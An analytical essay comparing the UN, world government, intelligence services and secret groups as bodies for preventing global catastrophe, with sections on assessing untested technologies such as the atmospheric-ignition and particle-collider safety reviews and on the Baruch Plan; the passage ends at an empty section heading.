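# Who should prevent global catastrophe? The United Nations, world government, intelligence services and secret groups compared

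## What preventing a global catastrophe requires of an institution

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could plausibly kill a tenth or more of the world's population, or do comparable damage. Common examples are nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, a large asteroid impact and some uses of artificial intelligence. Responsibility for these dangers is scattered across treaties, United Nations agencies, national governments and scientific networks. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey first published in 2019, examined the arrangements for each danger and found no central body with the power to foresee such risks or coordinate the response.

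Four kinds of institution might take on the task of preventing global catastrophe: the United Nations, a world government, the intelligence services, or a secret group acting on its own judgement. They are hard to compare without first defining the task, the boundaries between the candidates, and the criteria for judging them.

### How large a disaster counts

A tenth of the world's population is now roughly 800 million people. An existential risk is worse still, because it threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A plague that killed one person in five would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. The boundary is blurry. Rhodes and Kemp suggest that a worldwide collapse of civilisation could mark the lower edge of existential risk, because nobody knows how a collapse would unfold among people who still had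 weapons of mass destruction.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a threshold slightly higher than a tenth in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He defines "civilizational devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression cut world output by at most about 15 per cent, and output largely recovered within a few years.

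He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted the level of harm at which a reasonable person would accept drastic measures that she would otherwise reject. Someone who values living in a sovereign state, for example, might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. A body that held exceptional powers to prevent harm on that scale would have no excuse for using them against ordinary crime or politics.

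### Foreseeing, deciding, enforcing

Preventing a global catastrophe involves three tasks: foreseeing the danger, deciding what to do about it, and enforcing the decision on those who would rather ignore it. Being good at one of these tasks does not make an institution good at the others.

The member states of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to ban germ weapons decades ago. But the treaty has no inspection system, because an attempt to negotiate one failed in the early 2000s, and it has very little capacity to keep up with the science. When Rhodes and Kemp surveyed it, its support unit had three staff, while the organisation that oversees the parallel ban on chemical weapons had around 500 and a budget of about 70 million euros a year. Astronomers and space agencies watch for asteroids fairly well, but the arrangements for coping with an impact are thin. Saying that the UN could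 handle a threat, or that intelligence services would know about it, is therefore at most a third of an answer.

### Where the danger comes from

Bostrom calls today's world order the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. First, police forces cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose. Second, states have no reliable way to solve their collective problems, especially when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and governments act from a wide, recognisably human range of motives. Many pursue money, status or comfort, but a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

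Scholars of international relations have long used "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" also includes states' limited control over individuals. Even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, and the world survives because one murderer can do only so much damage.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely for a world still in this condition. He regards the question as open, and claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. His classification of dangers is useful whether or not the hypothesis is true, because it sorts them by who does the damage and why, which largely determines what kind of institution could help.

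Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the "easy nukes" scenario, a bomb takes only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. This is the standard example of a **Type-1** vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups gain the means of mass destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred, which is more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Preventing such attacks requires policing individuals, which means noticing their preparations and stopping them in time.

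Bostrom guesses that changing the minds of half the would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only something like 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many of them a given technology would require. It might take one, ten or a thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. With 8,000 would-be destroyers, the catastrophe happens if the required number is between 1 and 8,000, a range of 3.9 orders of magnitude. Cutting them to 4,000 prevents it only if the required number is between 4,000 and 8,000, which is 0.3 of an order of magnitude, or about 8 per cent of the range.

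In a **Type-2a** vulnerability, those who would cause the catastrophe are powerful and sane. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate, so striking first gained little. If missile submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect, each government would have had a strong reason to strike before the other did, a situation Bostrom calls "safe first strike". Preventing this kind of catastrophe requires restraining states. Watching citizens more closely would do little good and might do harm, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax, conscript and propagandise their populations effectively.

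States also need restraining in a **Type-2b** vulnerability, though for a different reason. Suppose the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, so that the world faced warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of three. No single driver or factory owner would do noticeable damage, but together they would wreck civilisation. Every government would have to regulate its own economy, but each would gain by leaving the cost to the others. Intensive surveillance of individuals would be unnecessary, because emissions build up slowly and the authorities could penalise polluters afterwards.

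The remaining danger is an accident. A **Type-0** vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk, so that sensible, well-coordinated people could weigh the benefits against the costs, go ahead, and be disastrously wrong. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. The chance of this is negligible according to existing analysis, but he worries that such an analysis could contain a mistake. The remedy is more checking before the first trial and a willingness to wait. Even so, one careful laboratory achieves little if careless ones soon get the same technology.

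A danger can fall into more than one of these categories. If one person could release a germ that killed billions, every state would have to police its own population, and a single state that declined, perhaps out of respect for privacy, would leave everyone else exposed. Bostrom uses this reasoning to argue that a vulnerable world needs strong global governance as well as strong policing.

### The four candidates

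The **United Nations** is an association of 193 states, founded in 1945. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) groups its Security Council with bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund. Like governments, these bodies issue rules, attach consequences to breaking them and claim the authority to do so. But they do not try to monopolise the legitimate use of force within a territory, and their design and major actions require the consent of states.

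A **world government** would not depend on that consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes it as all humankind united under "one common political authority". To prevent catastrophes, that authority would need law that binds all states and people, and the means to enforce it against any of them, including the strongest. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, counts the League of Nations and the United Nations as the most ambitious attempts so far at "limited forms of world government". That is fair as history, but those limits are what separate the United Nations from a world government. Turchin (2018), in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks*, also lists a "super United Nations" separately from a totalitarian world government.

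A **singleton** is a broader notion still. Bostrom defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone enforced on everyone else. The last two are not governments in the ordinary sense. A government that ruled the whole Earth would also not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. An argument for a singleton is therefore not necessarily an argument for a world government.

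An **intelligence service** is a state agency that collects and assesses secret information for one government and sometimes acts covertly on its behalf. Rhodes and Kemp thought that cooperation among these agencies might be a vital part of managing catastrophic risk, but they could not assess how much of it happens.

A **secret group** operates outside the state's chain of command and hides its existence, membership or purpose from the people its actions affect. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its existence from nearly everyone, but it answered to the American president, so it was a secret government programme rather than a secret group. A few physicists who privately agreed to suppress a discovery and told nobody why would be a secret group, even if their motives were good. A company with trade secrets, or a laboratory that withholds the recipe for a dangerous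 virus, is not a secret group if outsiders know that it exists, who runs it and what it is for. They can then complain to someone, sue it or ask a legislature to shut it down.

### Four standards for judging them

**Legitimacy** has two meanings. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has that right. It can have either kind of legitimacy without the other, but prevention needs both. An institution wrongs the people it forces to comply if it has no right to rule, and it will have to force many more people if they don't believe it has that right.

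Buchanan and Keohane argue that when an institution has the right to rule, people have a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, whatever they think of any particular rule. A club member, for example, has such a reason to keep the club's rules because she agreed to. This matters a good deal for catastrophic risk, because most of the public won't be able to check whether a given ban is wise.

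They propose three tests. *Minimal moral acceptability* means that the institution does not persist in serious injustice, especially violations of the least disputed human rights: physical security, liberty and subsistence. *Comparative benefit* means that it provides goods people could not otherwise get. Its claim is weaker if a feasible and morally acceptable alternative would do significantly better and the transition to it would not be too burdensome. *Institutional integrity* means that its conduct does not grossly depart from its own procedures and professed goals. They cite the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food, as a cautionary case. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and the most damning charge was that the UN's overseers had not followed the prescribed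 accountability procedures.

The more of these conditions an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, but they are not strict requirements. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution might fail one or two and still be legitimate if there were no feasible alternative and life without it were grim enough. Catastrophe prevention seems to fit this exemption, which is worrying because any institution that claims to prevent human extinction could invoke it. However, Buchanan and Keohane also require reason to believe that the institution has the resources and political will to correct its failing.

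Outsiders often cannot tell whether a body passes the tests. Buchanan and Keohane compare these outsiders to a used-car buyer whose seller will not let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer may infer that something is wrong. Similarly, an institution that persistently withholds the information its critics need creates a presumption that it is illegitimate. This presumption counts heavily against secret groups, and to some extent against intelligence services.

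Buchanan and Keohane's standard normally requires the continuing consent of democratic states, though that consent is not sufficient. It does not require worldwide democracy, because no worldwide political community exists to exercise it. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, similarly accepts that international institutions can earn some legitimacy from their results without being democratic. This leniency should not extend to a world government, because Buchanan and Keohane set their standard for bodies that generally do not wield coercive power, and a world government would wield more of it than any state ever has.

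**Neutrality** means not taking the side of any state, company or faction, in judgment or in action. It differs from impartiality, which is applying the same rules to everyone in the same way, and from independence, which is freedom from outside control. According to research that Buchanan and Keohane cite, the International Monetary Fund fell short of impartiality in the 1990s when it relaxed enforcement for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. The World Bank has lacked independence to the extent that it has had to answer to its biggest donors. A body can be impartial or independent without being neutral. Inspectors might apply the Non-Proliferation Treaty impartially, but the treaty would still recognise five states as nuclear powers and forbid the bomb to its other members. Similarly, a billionaire's foundation may be free of outside control and still take a side.

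**Long-term vision** is the ability to give weight to dangers decades away and to keep a policy through changes of leadership. Both are difficult. Bostrom points out that by the time one reluctant country is ready to sign an agreement, another that had already accepted it may no longer support it. Waiting for a clear warning is risky because surveillance systems and enforcement treaties take years to set up, and in a bad case the warning might come only days or hours before the catastrophe.

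The last standard is the **ability to assess untested technologies**. These are technologies whose worst effects nobody can learn by trial, either because nobody has used them or because a single trial could cause the catastrophe. Preventing Type-0 dangers depends almost entirely on this ability. Preventing the other types also requires it, since an institution cannot police or restrain something until someone has recognised it as dangerous.

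### When the standards conflict

No candidate can maximise all four requirements, because they conflict. In the world of easy nukes, a government might discover the secret first and ban research in nuclear physics. It would have assessed an untested technology correctly, but legitimacy would require it to justify the ban in public, and Bostrom notes that it could not do so in any detail without spreading the knowledge it wants to contain. Physicists left idle by the ban would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Others might publish in protest. Something like this happened in the late 1970s, when the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment.

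Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness has drawbacks, since negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture aggressively, which makes talks more likely to break down. Buchanan and Keohane still favour a strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency. They argue that further public discussion can repair the damage from too much openness, whereas the public has no democratic remedy when unaccountable officials act in secret. This argument works well for trade policy, but it is weaker when the information disclosed is a recipe for mass killing, because discussion cannot make the recipe secret again.

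Legitimacy is also in tension with neutrality. Democratic states tend to be richer than other states, so a body that needs their continuing consent may favour their interests over those of the world's poorest people, a difficulty that Buchanan and Keohane raise themselves. Legitimacy is in tension with long-term vision too, because Buchanan and Keohane want an institution's goals to stay open to challenge and revision, while preventing a danger fifty years away requires a policy that later governments will not undo.

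The sharpest conflict is between all of these standards and effectiveness. Bostrom writes that, as far as his hypothesis goes, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a rescue scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. He does not recommend this, and he leaves the overall balance of arguments open. The scheme might work, but it would come from a body that was not neutral and that most of the world had never authorised. How much of that people should tolerate depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the superpower would probably make that estimate itself.

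## Judging a technology before it has been tried

People usually make technologies safe by trial and error. When boilers burst and aircraft crashed, engineers investigated and changed the design. This works only if people survive to learn from a failure and can try again. If the first bad trial could kill a tenth of humanity, someone has to judge the technology beforehand, from theory, smaller experiments and similar events in nature.

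Even for ordinary technologies, trial and error has a weakness that Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the "dilemma of control". A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Once the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change. For example, builders had put asbestos in millions of buildings by the time its death toll was plain. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes this difficulty to the people and institutions that have adjusted to the technology and want it to continue.

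Collingridge wanted society to choose technologies that it could correct later, rather than rely on better forecasting, which he did not expect to solve the problem. This is good advice about asbestos, which people can remove at great expense, but it fails when a technology kills everyone who could correct the mistake. The early judgement of a catastrophic technology may therefore be the only one, even though people make it when they know least.

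### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose experts report that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of disaster if the experts' argument is sound. The real chance has to include the possibility that they have made a mistake:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

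Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound. P(X | A), the number in the report, is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is the probability if it is flawed.

Suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that even with a flaw the chance of disaster is only one in a thousand. The first term is then 0.999 times one in a billion, or almost exactly one in a billion. The second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and 99.9 per cent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

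Lowering the reported chance of disaster therefore barely changes the total chance. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below one in 10<sup>40</sup>. With the same two guesses about flaws, the total would still be one in a million.

The guesses matter a great deal, and some are easier to check than others. Retractions give some evidence of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical journals which implies that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

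An argument can be wrong because its theory is inadequate, because it applies a good theory through a bad model, or because its calculations contain a mistake. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody in his day knew about radioactive heating. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

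There is much less evidence about P(X | not A). A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so this probability depends on how plausible the danger was before anyone offered the argument. If the danger is so far-fetched that its chance is one in a million even when the argument fails, the possibility of a flaw adds only one in a billion, and the total is about two in a billion. Someone who starts with one in a thousand and someone who starts with one in a million can use the formula to see that they disagree about this probability, but not to settle who is right.

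One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil could do this, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause disaster and the two risks cancel out. Another objection is that their argument might be flawed. They accept this, but even someone 90 per cent sure that the argument is wrong should raise the one in a billion estimate to about one in ten million.

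The remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Real arguments are seldom this independent, because they tend to rely on the same physics.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project asked whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the air. They feared that the heat would make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and that the energy released would heat the neighbouring air and spread the reaction around the world.

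Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, who worked on the project, answered the question in report LA-602. The reaction can spread only if fusion releases energy faster than the hot air loses it, mainly as radiation. Even after deliberately exaggerating how readily nitrogen reacts, they found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, and at around 100 billion degrees the losses were only a small multiple of the gains. But to heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to burn about a thousand tonnes of fissile material with perfect efficiency, and real bombs contained kilograms. Even then, a further process would have drained energy from the reaction as it spread.

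The physicists were less categorical than later accounts suggest. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) notes that they left open a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way. They also called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, so they wrote up this version of the analysis the year after the first bomb test.

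Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck in a 1959 interview that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could derive such a figure. Hans Bethe, a senior physicist at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

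The physicists were almost certainly right about the atmosphere, and the best reason to think so is that their margin was large enough for the conclusion to survive a bad model. Competent people can make serious modelling errors even when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 designers from the same laboratory predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the theory but had left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman and contaminated part of the Marshall Islands. Still, Castle Bravo released only as much energy as the fission of somewhat under a tonne of material, roughly a thousandth of what LA-602 required.

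However, the wartime process was a poor way to make the decision. Because the project was secret, almost none of the people who would have died knew there was a question. The reviewers worked for the organisation that wanted to build the bomb. And if Compton's account is true, one official chose how much risk all of humanity should bear.

### The collider reviews

Physicists had to answer similar questions in public half a century later. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was built to smash gold nuclei together. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the controversy, *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter in July 1999 asking whether the machine could make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned the possibility of strangelets, hypothetical specks of the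 strange matter in Bostrom's Type-0 example. Newspapers reported this, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues made a theoretical and an empirical argument in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The theoretical argument was that a strangelet disaster requires several unlikely things to be true together: strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last long enough and carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to produce them. The empirical argument relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. About 10<sup>28</sup> relevant collisions between iron nuclei have taken place on the Moon's surface without destroying the Moon.

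In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) reasoned that strangelets made in space would end up inside stars and blow them up, so the rarity of such explosions limits how often dangerous strangelets can form. They put the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth over ten years at less than two in 100 million, and concluded that it was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

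Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied that limit by the world's population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions allowed for up to 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. These figures were upper limits, and he stressed that the true risk might well be zero. He objected that physicists had presented the limits as reassuring in themselves. In the first version of its paper, the Brookhaven panel had even described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

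De Rújula replied that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the number of people on Earth. That is a bad answer, because this is the ordinary way to weigh a risk. The Brookhaven panel withdrew the reassuring language and stated that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. It also made the stronger point that no limit on the risk is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily strange physics. The panel's confidence rested on the theory, which Kent did not challenge. But as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought fresh authorisation on the basis of the revised paper.

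Richard Posner, an American federal judge, went further than Kent. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, he compared the costs and benefits of RHIC and concluded that it was probably not worth the risk.

In 2005, two outsiders, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, found a flaw in the safety argument under which RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even if planets were often destroyed, every observer would be living on one that had survived. After correcting for this, they still found that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year.

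The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN, also changed under criticism. The Brookhaven panel had dismissed the risk of creating black holes because gravity between particles is far too weak. In 2001 physicists suggested that extra dimensions of space might make gravity strong enough for the LHC to produce a black hole every second. A CERN panel answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. But nobody had observed this evaporation, and in 2004 William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold called it an open question whether it happens.

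CERN then commissioned another review. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays hitting Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. However, a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move so fast that it passed straight through the planet, whereas one made in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. The reviewers therefore relied on the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, these stars would have been destroyed long ago.

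*The Black Hole Case* finds that physicists repeatedly and quietly dropped arguments they had presented as beyond doubt. Ord and colleagues view the 2008 analysis more favorably because its arguments back one another up. If black holes do not evaporate, the evidence from the stars still counts. Both descriptions seem fair. The final argument was much better than the first, largely because critics kept asking questions.

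Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought that the 2008 review should not be treated as final. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the LHC, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good basis for such confidence. A physicist could reply that a stable black hole would violate basic principles of quantum mechanics or relativity, so the chance of disaster given a flaw is far smaller. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but that does little to settle the matter, because the same outcome would have been almost certain even if the risk of disaster had been one in a million.

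### What an assessor needs

Checking arguments like these takes permanent technical staff. The calculation by Dar and his colleagues had around 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3 per cent. Some of the staff should be specialists in risk, since Kent found that excellent physicists had misinterpreted probabilities.

The staff also need the developers' data. Ellis and colleagues could strengthen the case on strangelets because they had RHIC's measurements of the particles its collisions produced. A body limited to synthesising published research, like the UN's scientific panel on AI, would struggle to judge a technology whose developers don't publish the important results.

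Independence from the project's sponsors is harder to arrange, because the people who understand a technology best usually work on it. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked in CERN's theory division. Particle physicists also remembered that many of them had lost their jobs after the US Congress cancelled a giant collider in Texas in 1993, having spent $2 billion on it. This doesn't make their conclusions wrong, but it gives everyone else a reason to want a second opinion. Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the assessment. The physicist Francesco Calogero proposed that a "blue team" make an objective assessment while a "red team" tried to show that the experiment was dangerous, and that the two teams criticise each other's work.

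An assessor needs critics all the more because it cannot easily learn from its record. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction the way intelligence analysts can score their forecasts of elections and coups. The nearest substitute is to test the model behind the forecast on smaller and more frequent accidents.

Finally, someone has to decide how much risk is too much. Kent discusses several possible limits, which differ enormously.

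| Basis for the limit | Highest tolerable risk of global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit for the first bomb test | 3 in a million, for the one test |
| No worse than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid | about 1 in a billion per year |
| Less than one expected death | well below 1 in 6 billion, for the whole experiment |
| Consistency with British rules on nuclear waste | well below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year |
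| The same, counting future generations | well below 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> per year |

The loosest and strictest limits differ by some 16 orders of magnitude, so whoever chooses the limit may in effect choose the verdict. Kent therefore wanted the limit agreed before anyone proposed a particular experiment. The choice is political, and expertise in physics gives nobody a special right to make it.

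### False alarms

A strict limit will sometimes stop safe technologies. An assessor might review 1,000 technologies, one of which would cause a catastrophe. If it catches that one and wrongly condemns only 5 per cent of the rest, it will raise about 51 alarms, 50 of them false. Each false alarm could deprive the world of a medicine, a source of energy or a defence against some other catastrophe, and after enough of them people may start to ignore the assessor's warnings.

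Waiting for firm probabilities is not a solution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which applies this reasoning to AI, notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. When people have to choose, doing nothing is one of the options, and they have to compare it with the others using whatever rough estimates they have.

A more promising approach is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of danger might justify a delay, another review or a smaller experiment, but a permanent ban should require much stronger evidence. Kent suggested that Brookhaven could have tested its understanding of the new physics before running RHIC in full. At the LHC, the first thousand heavy-ion collisions were enough for an initial check of the model behind the strangelet argument. Staged testing works only if the danger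 grows with the scale of the trial, because otherwise a single unlucky collision could be fatal.

Delay also does less harm when the assessment starts early. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) analysed the black-hole risk from a collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy while it was still a proposal. At this stage of Collingridge's dilemma, a project is easier to change because nobody has yet spent billions on the machine or built a career around it.

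### When publishing the analysis is dangerous

The collider reviews could be public because private individuals can't build a collider, but a review of an engineered virus might show readers how to make it. In wartime, asking publicly whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere would have revealed to Germany that the United States was working on one, and physicists had already tried to keep fission research out of the journals for similar reasons. LA-602, the report on atmospheric ignition, was freely available online until the US nuclear security agency ordered its withdrawal, apparently because of fears after the attacks of September 2001. It has since become public again.

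But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom were not on the Brookhaven panel, and they could correct its reasoning only because they could read it. When the details are too dangerous to publish, the assessor can give them to a red team of outsiders with security clearance and publish the reviewers' names, the limit they applied and their conclusion. The public would then know whom to question, though it would still have to trust whoever picked the red team.

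## The United Nations and the limits of consent

Almost every state belongs to the United Nations, but the UN can do very little about catastrophic risk unless the states it would restrain agree. Governments choose whether to join a treaty, fund the agency that runs it, and admit its inspectors. The five permanent members of the Security Council can also each block any attempt by the UN to punish them.

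### Powers under the Charter

The UN Charter gives little binding power to the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. The Assembly can debate almost any danger and sets the UN's budget, but its resolutions on weapons or technology are only recommendations, which governments can legally ignore.

The Security Council's 15 members can impose sanctions or authorise force against a threat to peace, and every UN member has promised to carry out the Council's decisions. A resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. A permanent member can veto sanctions or force against itself, because a party to a dispute has to abstain only when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement. It can also block any Charter amendment that would remove its veto.

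When its five permanent members agree, the Security Council can act almost like a legislature. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. Unlike a treaty, the resolution binds governments whether or not they sign it. It is the UN measure that comes closest to addressing Bostrom's Type-1 dangers, in which individuals or small groups get the means of mass destruction. But each government writes and enforces its own laws, and the Council's committee only reports on their progress. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal study of made-to-order DNA, lists the resolution among the main binding rules on biological danger. None of these rules explicitly mentions synthetic biology, although lawyers generally interpret such rules as covering new techniques.

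The Secretary-General, who runs the UN's staff, has one important political power of his own. Under Article 99 of the Charter, he can bring to the Council any matter he thinks may threaten international peace. He can therefore raise a catastrophic risk that no government wants to raise, but he can't make the Council act. In December 2023 António Guterres invoked Article 99 over the war in Gaza, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution calling for a ceasefire.

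Separate agencies, each with its own members and budget, do much of the practical work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from power stations to bombs. It can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish one, and a government in a dispute with the agency can restrict its access, as Iran has done. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which works with the UN but is independent of it, routinely inspects the sites its members declare. Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection of another, though none did in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

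The World Health Organization (WHO) has no right to enter a country without permission. Its team investigating the origin of COVID-19 did not reach Wuhan until January 2021, about a year after the outbreak began there. Members can also stop paying an agency or leave it, as the United States has left the WHO.

### The Baruch Plan

The UN faced a hard test within a year of its founding. On 14 June 1946 the American delegate to its new Atomic Energy Commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed putting atomic energy under international ownership. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, was offering to give up its monopoly.

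The plan drew on a report delivered in March by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Their advisers, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspection alone could work. Nuclear electricity and nuclear bombs require much of the same ore, equipment and skill, so inspectors would constantly have to guess at a country's intentions.

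The proposed solution was to take the dangerous work away from national governments. An International Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on mining uranium and thorium. It would also refine the ores, own the materials and run the plants. Inspectors would look for anyone else doing this work. A government's own uranium mine would itself be a violation, so nobody would need to establish what it was for.

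Baruch added punishments and insisted that no permanent member should be able to veto them. Several of the states most likely to build a bomb had permanent seats, so a ban whose punishments they could veto would have bound only weaker states. But it's doubtful that removing the veto would have achieved much, because punishing the Soviet Union or the United States for building bombs would probably have meant a world war.

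The Soviet Union objected that the UN would not be even-handed. The United States and its allies could outvote the Soviets on almost anything, and China's permanent seat belonged to the anti-communist Nationalist government. Without a veto, Moscow would have had to open its mines and factories to a body its rivals dominated, and accept whatever punishment that body chose.

The Soviet Union also objected to the order of events. Under Baruch's plan, other countries would accept controls first, and the United States would dismantle its bombs once the system was working. This would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb while its main rival still had some. The Soviet counter-proposal required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone discussed inspection, so they would have had no means of checking whether Stalin was building one. Moving in stages could have reduced the imbalance,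 but even after disarming, the Americans would still have known how to make the weapon.

In December 1946 the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed the Security Council's approval, and the Soviet Union opposed it and could veto it there. The plan would have abolished the veto for atomic crimes, which required the consent of the states that held the veto. Talks continued until 1948 while the United States and the Soviet Union worked on weapons, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Disappointment with the UN helped the campaign for a world federation, and a few people in the West argued for threatening or starting a war before Stalin had the bomb.

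Historians still disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had initially welcomed it, wrote in 1961 that it had great merits and was generous for a country with a nuclear monopoly, but he complained that Congress had insisted on clauses that the Russians were known to oppose. The Cold War historians Melvyn Leffler and David Painter, among others, have questioned whether it was a genuine attempt at cooperation. The United States kept making bombs during the talks and tested one at Bikini Atoll less than three weeks after Baruch's speech.

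I would not make the outcome depend on American motives, because Stalin was rushing to build a bomb and resisted inspection throughout.

 A more generous offer would probably have failed too, although it would have cost the Americans little to make one and find out.

### Which dangers the UN covers

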